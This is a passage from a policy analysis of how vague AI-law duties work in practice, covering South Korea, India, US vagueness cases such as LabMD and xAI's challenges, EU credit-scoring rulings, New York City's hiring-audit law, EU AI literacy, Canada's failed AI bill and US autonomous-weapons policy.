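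Providers don't have to give notice when the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name. AI that a company uses only for its own internal business is also exempt, and this exemption may be broader than it looks.

#### The bank that doesn't "provide" AI

A bank that builds its own software to screen loan applicants is using AI in an area the act names. But the act regulates companies that "provide" AI or AI-based products and services. The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally, so it has no duty to tell applicants about the software.

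Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul in November 2026 (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, ZDNet Korea). Kang wanted the government to rule out the bank's reading, and did not claim that it was correct. An applicant who doesn't know that software assessed them can hardly challenge the result. Colorado avoided this problem by imposing duties on any company that uses the technology in decisions about people.

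Kang also found it unclear whether high-impact AI includes software that prices insurance or trades shares automatically, or personnel software used for purposes other than hiring. If an employee makes the final decision after seeing an AI score, someone must also work out how much the score affected that decision. Some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the legal definition.

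Companies can ask the ministry whether their system is high-impact. The draft decree included a 30-day procedure for these requests, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. Amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026, dealt with other matters, such as having public agencies consider AI products first and helping people who have trouble using AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

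#### At least a year without fines

The ministry has promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths or human rights violations. It may extend this grace period as international standards and market conditions change, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A help desk answers companies' questions in the meantime.

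IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents describing the grace period's intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry had refused to suspend the duties, but for most companies the grace period has nearly the same result. The delay is easier to justify for unclear duties than for clear ones. A bank may not know whether the act covers it, but a company that makes deepfake software doesn't need a year to learn that it must label the videos.

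### What "reasonable restrictions" means in India

India's rules on AI-made content have to satisfy a much older broad phrase. Article 19 of the constitution guarantees citizens freedom of speech, but its second clause lets the state impose "reasonable restrictions" by law. The restriction must serve one of eight interests:

- India's sovereignty and integrity
- the security of the state
- friendly relations with foreign states
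- public order
- decency or morality
- preventing contempt of court
- preventing defamation
- preventing incitement to an offense

The Supreme Court treats this list as complete. For example, the government can restrict speech for being false only if the falsehood also threatens one of the eight interests.

The list doesn't settle how far a restriction may go. In *State of Madras v. V. G. Row* (1952), the Supreme Court told judges to assess reasonableness case by case rather than by one abstract test. It told them to consider the right at stake, the purpose of the restriction, how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the restriction is disproportionate to that problem, and the conditions at the time.

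In more recent judgments, courts organize these considerations into a proportionality test with four questions. The test could apply, for example, to a rule that every realistic AI-made video must carry a label.

1. Does the rule have a legitimate purpose? Preventing defamation and public disorder would qualify.
2. Does the measure help to achieve it? A label can warn viewers that an event didn't happen.
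3. Would a less restrictive measure work as well? If a small label warns viewers just as effectively, the state should not demand a large one.
4. Is the benefit worth the burden on speech? A label on a fake news report costs the speaker little, but a label covering half of a satirical cartoon might ruin it.

The questions make a judge's reasoning easier to follow, but the last two still leave a lot to judgment. The Supreme Court has also objected to vague wording in the restrictions themselves. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), it struck down a criminal ban on online messages that were "grossly offensive" or caused "annoyance", partly because people couldn't tell what the ban covered.

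#### From a tenth of the screen to "prominent"

In October 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed changes to its IT rules, which online services must follow to keep their legal immunity for what users post. The changes would have required services that offer tools for making synthetic content to add a label covering at least 10% of the visible area or, for audio, the first 10% of the running time.

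An inspector could have checked compliance by measuring the label or timing the disclosure. On a video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the label would have been a strip 108 pixels high across the full width. A 30-second voice message would have opened with three seconds of disclosure, but a two-hour audiobook would have needed twelve minutes. Technology companies objected that the 10% figure was too rigid.

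The ministry dropped the 10% figure from the final rules, which it published on February 10, 2026. A label must now be prominent and easy to notice. Audio must start with a prominent disclosure, so the audiobook can open with a single sentence. But a company that puts small gray letters in the corner of a video can argue that they are prominent enough, and officials will have to judge case by case. The ministry could have kept a number and still avoided the absurd results, for instance by requiring a minimum letter height on screen and five seconds of disclosure for audio.

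The final rules are clearer than the draft about which content needs a label. They cover audio and visual content that shows a person or event in a way that people would probably take for real. They exclude routine editing in good faith, such as adjusting colors or reducing noise, if it leaves the meaning unchanged. A company must also embed permanent metadata showing where the content came from, as far as technically feasible.

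In India, social media services with more than five million registered users must also ask users to declare whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with "appropriate" technical measures, and label the post if it is synthetic. The rules set no accuracy rate for these checks. A service whose software misses one deepfake in five can't tell from the rules whether its measures are appropriate.

#### Three hours to remove a post

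While the label rule became less exact, the removal deadlines became much shorter.

| Reason for removal | Old deadline | Deadline since February 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or an official government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |

These deadlines apply to all unlawful content, not only AI-made content. Compliance is easy to check, and victims of fake intimate images have good reason to want the deadlines, because other users can copy a video thousands of times in a day.

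The drawback is that platforms must meet an exact deadline even though the reason for removal may be vague. Suppose an official orders a platform at 11 p.m. to remove a satirical AI video of a minister, saying it threatens public order. The platform has until 2 a.m. to decide whether to obey, which is too little time to ask a court whether the restriction is reasonable. If it refuses and turns out to be wrong, it risks losing its immunity. Most platforms will probably remove the video. If anyone sues, a judge may consider the four questions months later.

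### How the three approaches compare

| | China | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Six and a half months from the interim measures to TC260-003 | Thirteen months from the vote on the act to the decree | Under four months from the draft to the final rules |
| Most precise part | Pass rates for answers and training data | The compute threshold | Removal deadlines |
| Broadest part | Risks such as harming "the national image" | "Significant" effects on rights | "Prominent" labels and "appropriate" checks |
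| What officials decide | Which services to register | Which systems are high-impact, and when fines begin | Which posts to order removed |

The times aren't strictly comparable, since India amended existing rules while South Korea was preparing its first general AI law. China was quick partly because its committee didn't need a legislative vote and could replace its first document with a fuller one the following year.

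China sets the most exact numbers of the three countries but still leaves officials a great deal of power. A company there can calculate that 93% of its chatbot's answers are acceptable and still not know whether the authorities will let it launch. In South Korea, a company can launch without approval but may not know whether it is breaking the law. An Indian platform can challenge an order to take down a post in court, but it normally has to remove the post first.

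## What do courts do with broadly worded AI duties?

A company that can't tell what a broad duty requires can ask a court to strike the duty down, or wait to be sued and argue about its meaning then. American courts have usually let broadly worded statutes stand, but at least one has been much stricter about an order directed at a single company. In Europe, the Court of Justice has used two disputes over credit checks to work out what firms must tell the people they score.

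### Void for vagueness

Under the US Constitution, the government may not punish people or take their property without due process of law. The Supreme Court infers from this that a law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give fair notice, meaning that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or requires. A law is also void if it gives officials too little guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement, such as enforcement only against their political opponents.

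In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by". People could not know in advance what would annoy a stranger, and a police officer could arrest any group he disliked. India's Supreme Court later also struck down a ban on online messages that caused "annoyance".

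Courts apply the tests more or less strictly depending on the kind of law. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can study the law and ask regulators what it means. It tolerates less in criminal laws, and even less in laws that restrict speech, because people unsure of the limit will say less than the law allows. Companies that challenge AI laws therefore have good reason to argue that the laws regulate speech.

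### Why "reasonable care" usually survives

Judges have applied the word "reasonable" in negligence cases for well over a century, and they can use tests such as Learned Hand's to interpret it, even though it may seem no more precise than "annoying".

Courts can apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care to AI. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024, a Canadian small-claims tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The correct policy was on another page of the same website, so the tribunal didn't need to set a minimum accuracy rate.

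A US appeals court used similar reasoning about computer security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers had broken into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen data on more than 619,000 payment cards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices and doesn't mention computers. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what security the statute required. The court disagreed because the statute requires companies to weigh a practice's harm to consumers against its benefits, and after the second break-in Wyndham should have known that its security might fail that test.

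However, a law that uses the word "reasonable" can still be struck down as too vague. In 1921, the Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on charging an "unreasonable" price for necessities, because a grocer prosecuted over sugar prices had no settled measure of a fair price to consult. A duty of reasonable care against AI catastrophes, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would fall somewhere between these cases. The familiar phrase and civil penalties would have counted in its favor, and the lack of settled practices among developers would have counted against it. A court would probably have upheld the duty, though less confidently than it would apply reasonable care to a chatbot that misstates an airline's policy.

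### LabMD and the order to be reasonable

LabMD was a small laboratory in Atlanta that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and other files, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. This gave other LimeWire users access to a 1,718-page document containing names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and other details of about 9,300 patients. A security company called Tiversa found the document in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services, and passed the information to the FTC after LabMD refused.

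The FTC alleged in a 2013 case that LabMD's failure to provide "reasonable and appropriate" security was an unfair practice. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because the FTC's lawyers hadn't shown that anyone was harmed or likely to be. The commissioners reversed the dismissal in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped testing samples, to maintain a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD would also have had to get an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

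The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in June 2018. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice, so it didn't rule that the statute was too vague. The problem was how anyone would enforce the order. The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC thought LabMD had left out a necessary safeguard:

1. The FTC asks a trial judge to punish LabMD for disobeying the order.
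2. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable program needs the safeguard, and LabMD's expert testifies that it doesn't.
3. The order never mentions the safeguard, so the judge can't find clear and convincing evidence that LabMD disobeyed.
4. If the judge adds the safeguard to the order, the FTC can come back about another one, and the judge ends up managing LabMD's security.

The court wrote that the FTC's order "does not enjoin a specific act or practice". It suggested that if the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, a valid order could have required LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs. An inspector could check compliance by trying to install one.

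A statute can demand reasonable conduct, but an order has to specify what that conduct is, partly because of the penalties for violating it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, but in 2018 it could seek up to $41,484 for each violation of an order, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A company that disagreed with the FTC about one safeguard for 100 days would have risked more than $4 million in penalties.

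The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the same problem can arise anywhere. If SB 1047 had become law and California's attorney general had asked a judge to order a developer to "take reasonable care" before releasing a model, the judge would have had the same trouble enforcing that order. A workable order would have named a precaution, such as having outside virologists test the model first. An open-ended duty lets legislators avoid choosing precautions, but someone has to choose them before a court can order a company to comply.

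### How the FTC's orders changed

The FTC began writing more detailed security orders in 2019. In a January 2020 blog post, the head of its consumer protection bureau cited the LabMD decision as one reason. The new orders typically required specific measures, such as yearly staff training, encryption, controls on who can see data and a system for installing software updates. A senior manager had to certify compliance every year. The orders kept the general duty to run a comprehensive security program, but the FTC could now point to a missing measure without first establishing what "reasonable" meant.

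Its orders about AI are also fairly specific.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the order required | What stayed broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app (2021) | It misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts | Delete, within 90 days, the models and algorithms it had developed with users' facial data | Very little |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Its facial recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Stop using the technology for security for five years, and test any later system before use and every year | Whether the company can control the risks of a later system |
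| Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text (2025) | It advertised 98% accuracy, but a test on general text found 53% | Make no accuracy claims without evidence, and email customers about the case | What makes evidence "competent and reliable" |

The bans and deletions are the easiest terms to enforce because it is clear what would violate them. Rite Aid, for example, cannot use facial recognition for five years. The duties that would apply afterwards are more like the LabMD order, because the company would have to judge which risks it can control. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether these orders were specific enough. A company that settles has less reason to object to a vague term, especially if it expects to benefit from the vagueness later.

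### xAI's challenge to Colorado's law

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, to block the state's 2024 law on AI and discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six constitutional claims, one of which was vagueness. The company argued that its chatbot, Grok, was covered because customers could use it to screen résumés or process mortgage documents. Each violation could have cost $20,000.

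| Wording in the law | xAI's objection | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" | Undefined and uncertain | Negligence law has long used both, and the act presumed that companies following its listed steps had taken care |
| "Substantial factor" in a decision | Includes "any use" of AI to generate "any content" that is a basis for the decision, so it covers almost everything | This makes the law broad, which is different from unclear |
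| "High-level summaries" of training data and a "general statement" of uses | How high-level, and how general? | The attorney general could have said so in regulations |
| A "credible report" of discrimination | Would one consumer's complaint be enough? | Regulations could have answered this too |
| "Historical discrimination" | How far back, and does it include the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century? | None is obvious from the text |

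The last objection is the strongest. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded efforts to widen a pool of applicants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A company couldn't tell from those words which groups or periods counted, and the answer determined whether it was breaking the law or using an exemption.

xAI also objected that the attorney general could both write the rules and decide whom to sue, which gave him "virtually unfettered discretion". But many US agencies, including the FTC, both make and enforce rules. Regulations can also reduce the risk of arbitrary enforcement, since a company can hold the attorney general to what he has written. The objection would have been more convincing if he had started suing companies before writing any rules.

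#### The Justice Department's separate argument

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *xAI v. Weiser*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's collection of the court records, quotes the department's reasoning. The department argued that deployers had to monitor their systems for the risk of unlawful differences between groups and correct those differences, even though no court had found anything unlawful. Companies would therefore adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

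The Justice Department's objection doesn't depend on the law being vague. A statute that required employers to hire an exact number of people of each race would give fair notice but would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Replacing "reasonable care" with a list of steps would have addressed part of xAI's complaint, but it might have strengthened the Justice Department's objection if one of the steps was to equalize results.

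The prediction about how companies would behave is plausible but not certain. An employer that found that its software rejected too many applicants of one race could remove an input that didn't predict job performance, without giving anyone extra points for race. The employer would still have to look at results by race to find the problem.

#### How the freeze came about

A court ordered the freeze on enforcing Colorado's AI law, and the attorney general agreed to it. According to the docket, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the Justice Department join xAI's suit on April 24 but referred the requests for a freeze to Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung, who granted one on April 27. Cole instead reported, in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, that the attorney general had agreed to stop enforcing the law without a court telling him to, and that the chief judge had approved the freeze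 within hours.

The order bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement during the lawsuit. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. The order as entered on the docket isn't limited to xAI, though Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI.

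Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties the cost of litigation and wouldn't harm xAI, which didn't oppose it. He didn't discuss whether "reasonable care" or any other phrase was too vague, so the pause isn't evidence that xAI was right.

#### After Colorado replaced the law

Colorado's legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care in May 2026. A commentary in the National Law Review concluded that this made many of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. But the case remained open. The Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on November 16, lists no request for an injunction and no ruling on vagueness. The only new activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

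The freeze may matter more now than the lawsuit's original arguments, because Chung extended it to any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, appears to qualify. If xAI asked for an injunction in mid-January and the court ruled on March 1, the attorney general couldn't act over anything a company did up to March 15. Companies would be legally required to send explanations during those ten weeks, but no one could enforce the requirement.

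To continue the lawsuit, xAI would probably have to rewrite its complaint around the new law. It could challenge phrases such as "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable", but the attorney general's rules now explain both at length. xAI would also have to show that the phrases affect a developer like itself, since the duties to explain and review decisions fall on the companies that use the software.

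### California's "high-level summary"

A court has considered one of xAI's vagueness arguments in California. The state's AB 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how many data points they contain, which the developer can give as a general range
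- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, and asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision.

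Judge Bernal accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but found that the precise list after it probably made the requirement clear enough. xAI objected that the list was open-ended, so a developer couldn't know what else it had to include. Bernal replied that a law can be clear enough without any list of factors, so an incomplete list was unlikely to invalidate this one. xAI also objected that the law didn't define "dataset", but Bernal noted that the company had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

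Bernal left two questions open. The law refers in some places to data for "training" a system and in others to data for its "development", and he wanted evidence of how legislators and the industry used those terms. xAI also asked whether it had to describe data behind systems it had licensed from others. Bernal declined to answer because xAI hadn't claimed to have any such systems, and a company that challenges a law only as it applies to itself must actually face the problem it describes.

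The ruling was about whether xAI was likely to win, and Bernal warned that later evidence might change the result. The ruling also doesn't specify how much developers must write. A company that names 40 datasets with their owners and dates could call the result a high-level summary, and so could one that lists "public internet data" and "data from partners". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found that OpenAI and xAI had both described their sources in similarly broad groups. A law can thus be clear enough to be constitutional while companies still don't know whether they are complying with it.

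xAI appealed, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by November 28, and developers still had to publish their summaries.

The appeal is mostly about free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* considers a vagueness ruling less of a threat to other AI transparency laws than a ruling that the strictest free-speech test applies. This seems right, because legislators can replace "high-level summary" with a form to fill in if the phrase is too vague, but under the strictest test the form might be unconstitutional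 too.

### How Europe's top court gave two phrases content

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. National courts can ask the Court of Justice what phrases like these mean, and its answers bind courts throughout the EU.

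#### Who makes the decision?

The first case began when a bank in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it had used. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how scoring worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

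SCHUFA argued that it hadn't decided anything by calculating a credit score. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 for scores that a lender "draws strongly" on. If the court had accepted it, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain anything useful, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

An agency whose scores have this effect needs a legal basis for automated decisions, such as the person's explicit consent or a national law that allows them. In most cases, people must also be able to give their point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

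The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". Its decision was fairly easy because the German court had told it that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that rejected half of the applicants with poor scores would be a harder case, much like an employer in Colorado that bases a fifth of its decision on software. A credit agency also needs to know how its customers use its scores, because its own legal duties depend on that use.

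#### What is "meaningful information about the logic involved"?

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, didn't adequately explain the result, citing trade secrecy. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

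The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't simply send a complicated formula or describe every step of the calculation. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

The bank scorecard described earlier, for example, gave an applicant with two missed payments a 29% chance of default. Suppose the bank rejects anyone above 20%. Sending the applicant the equation would not be enough, but the bank could explain that it had compared their debts, missed payments and job history with those of past borrowers. It could add that with one missed payment instead of two, the estimate would have been about 15% and the bank would have approved the loan.

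A bank with a neural network could make the same kind of comparison by changing one input and running the model again. But if the missed payment mattered only for people with short job histories, a single comparison wouldn't reveal that. The bank would have to try several changes and choose which to report, and it might prefer those that make it look fair.

After the two rulings, a firm that makes a significant decision about someone by automated means, or supplies a score that others draw strongly on, must be ready to tell the person:

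- that it made an automated decision
- which of their personal data it used
- how it used those data to reach the result, in terms they can understand
- what consequences the decision may have for them

It normally has one month from the request to answer, and can take up to two more for complicated or numerous requests.

#### What happens to trade secrets

A firm can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method secret, though it doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a business secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that a country can't fix the balance between access and secrecy in advance for every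 case.

The firm can no longer decide by itself what counts as secret. The authority or court has to decide for each request, and might let the applicant see which data mattered but not their exact weights. This is slower than applying a fixed rule, and people who have lost a €10 phone contract may not think it worth the trouble.

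## Which broad duties were left without force?

Courts can clarify a broad duty only when someone brings a case. For years, no one brought one under New York City's law on hiring software or the EU's duty to train staff in AI, and a Canadian bill died before anyone could. Vague wording was rarely the only reason these duties had no force.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

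The audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and doesn't require audits to compare age groups. The employer in the Colorado example, whose software picked 11.9% of younger applicants and 2.5% of older ones, could comply with an audit that omits this gap.

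#### "Substantially assist or replace"

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Most people would probably say that a score substantially assists a recruiter who relies on it heavily along with an interview. But the department's rules limit the phrase to three situations, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out:

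- the employer relies on the tool's output alone
- the output counts for more than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgment

Suppose an employer gives 34% of the weight to an interview and 33% each to a written test and a software score, so the law doesn't apply. If the employer moves two percentage points from the interview to the software score, that score becomes the largest factor and the law applies, even though the software is the same and most applicants would get the same result.

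*Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (Crowell & Moring, 2023) reports that many commenters at a public hearing in January 2023 focused on the narrowed definition, the audits or the notices. The New York Civil Liberties Union testified that the department's proposed rules would "stymie the law's mandate" (NYCLU, 2023). The city had weakened the law by making a vague phrase much more specific.

#### What 155 students found

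Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the definition, and they don't have to tell anyone if they conclude it doesn't. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

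The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, or might have put the report where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many should. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

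An employer also has reasons not to publish a bad audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the employer puts the chance of paying the full amount at 1%, the expected cost is about $5,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination suit that costs the employer far more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results.

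#### Why the city found so little

The department mostly waited for complaints. But applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain, and those who do know can't see how much weight the employer gave the score. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about these tools from July 2023 to June 2025, the period that the New York State Comptroller later audited.

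Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling with complaints. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. The department hadn't followed its own workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office. In June 2025 the department's commissioner had told city legislators that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that it had received no new resources to make up for this when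 the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department accepted ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools, but it declined to look for violators beyond the complaints it received, to study why it received so few, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

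The department has since become more aggressive, though not visibly about hiring software. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026 with a larger budget. His *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) to the city council that May listed enforcement actions involving delivery workers' pay, restaurant fees and a used car dealer, among others, but none involving Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

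More inspectors would help with bad audits, but less with employers that never published an audit, unless the department also asked how those employers weigh their software's scores.

### How much AI literacy is "sufficient"?

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. Companies had to consider what these people already knew, how they would use the system and whom it would affect. The duty took effect on February 2, 2025, eighteen months before most of the Act was due to apply, and covered any company whose staff used an AI system at work.

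The Commission published questions and answers on the duty that May. It said a company should make sure its staff understand in general what AI is, which systems the company uses and what could go wrong with them, and then adapt the training to the risk. Employees who write advertisements with ChatGPT, for example, should know that it can make things up. The Commission didn't require a certificate, a test or a minimum number of hours, but suggested keeping a record of any training.

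This was sensible advice for a duty that covered both hospitals and advertising agencies, but it left "sufficient" undefined. Suppose a hospital shows 200 nurses a one-hour video about software that predicts which patients will get worse, and 30 of them still think a low score means a patient is safe. The hospital couldn't tell from the guidance whether it had done enough.

A company that neglected the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act faced little risk of a penalty. The Act's list of fines doesn't mention Article 4, so any penalty depended on national law, and national authorities were not due to start supervising the duty until August 2026.

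By then legislators had changed the duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to replace the companies' duty with an instruction to governments and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Parliament insisted on keeping a duty for companies but reworded it in terms of "support". The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45. The final text closely follows Parliament's wording.

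Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee a "sufficient level" for each person. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) concludes that the law requires no specific outcome. The hospital's video would probably be enough, whatever the 30 nurses learned from it. A company that does nothing still breaks the law. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German education platform KI-Campus, welcomed the result as a practical adjustment.

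The Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk duties, took effect on July 27, 2026. By then the original duty had been binding for almost 18 months. It ended about a week before any national authority was due to supervise it, so no regulator will decide what counted as "sufficient" under it.

### Canada's undefined "high-impact system"

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a bill that would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Companies responsible for a "high-impact system" would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that their safeguards worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. They would also have had to tell the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

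The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria set in regulations, which the government hadn't written. A bank couldn't tell whether its credit scorecard would be covered, although a breach could have cost it C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Legislators were also being asked to approve duties without knowing who would have them. The government expected to spend about two years on the regulations after the bill passed.

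In late 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed writing seven kinds of use into the bill:

- hiring and other employment decisions
- decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
- biometric identification
- moderating and recommending content online
- health care and emergency services
- courts and tribunals
- policing

The list resembled the EU's and would have answered much of the criticism. But a parliamentary committee was still working on the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills. The next government chose not to bring the act back in the same form, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, emphasized the economic benefits of AI more than regulation.

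Vagueness contributed to the act's failure by delaying it. The government spent well over a year defending a bill with no stated scope before it offered a list of seven uses, and the committee then had to consider major amendments. A bill that had named those uses in 2022 would have had a better chance of passing before the session ended. Critics had other complaints, including that the government had barely consulted the public and that the ministry that promotes the AI industry would also have regulated it. The privacy half of the bill also caused long disputes. The act died because the session ended, and a precise bill at the same stage would have died too.

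### Human judgment over weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, but has never defined "appropriate". In 2018, US diplomats told other governments that the word was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

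The phrase doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A ship's defensive gun may have to fire at several incoming missiles within seconds, faster than its crew could approve each target. The crew exercises judgment by deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and by watching what it does.

The directive gets most of its content from a review by senior officials. Unless an exception applies, they must approve an autonomous weapon twice.

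| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgment. The weapon can finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for instructions. There are plans for testing and a first legal review. |
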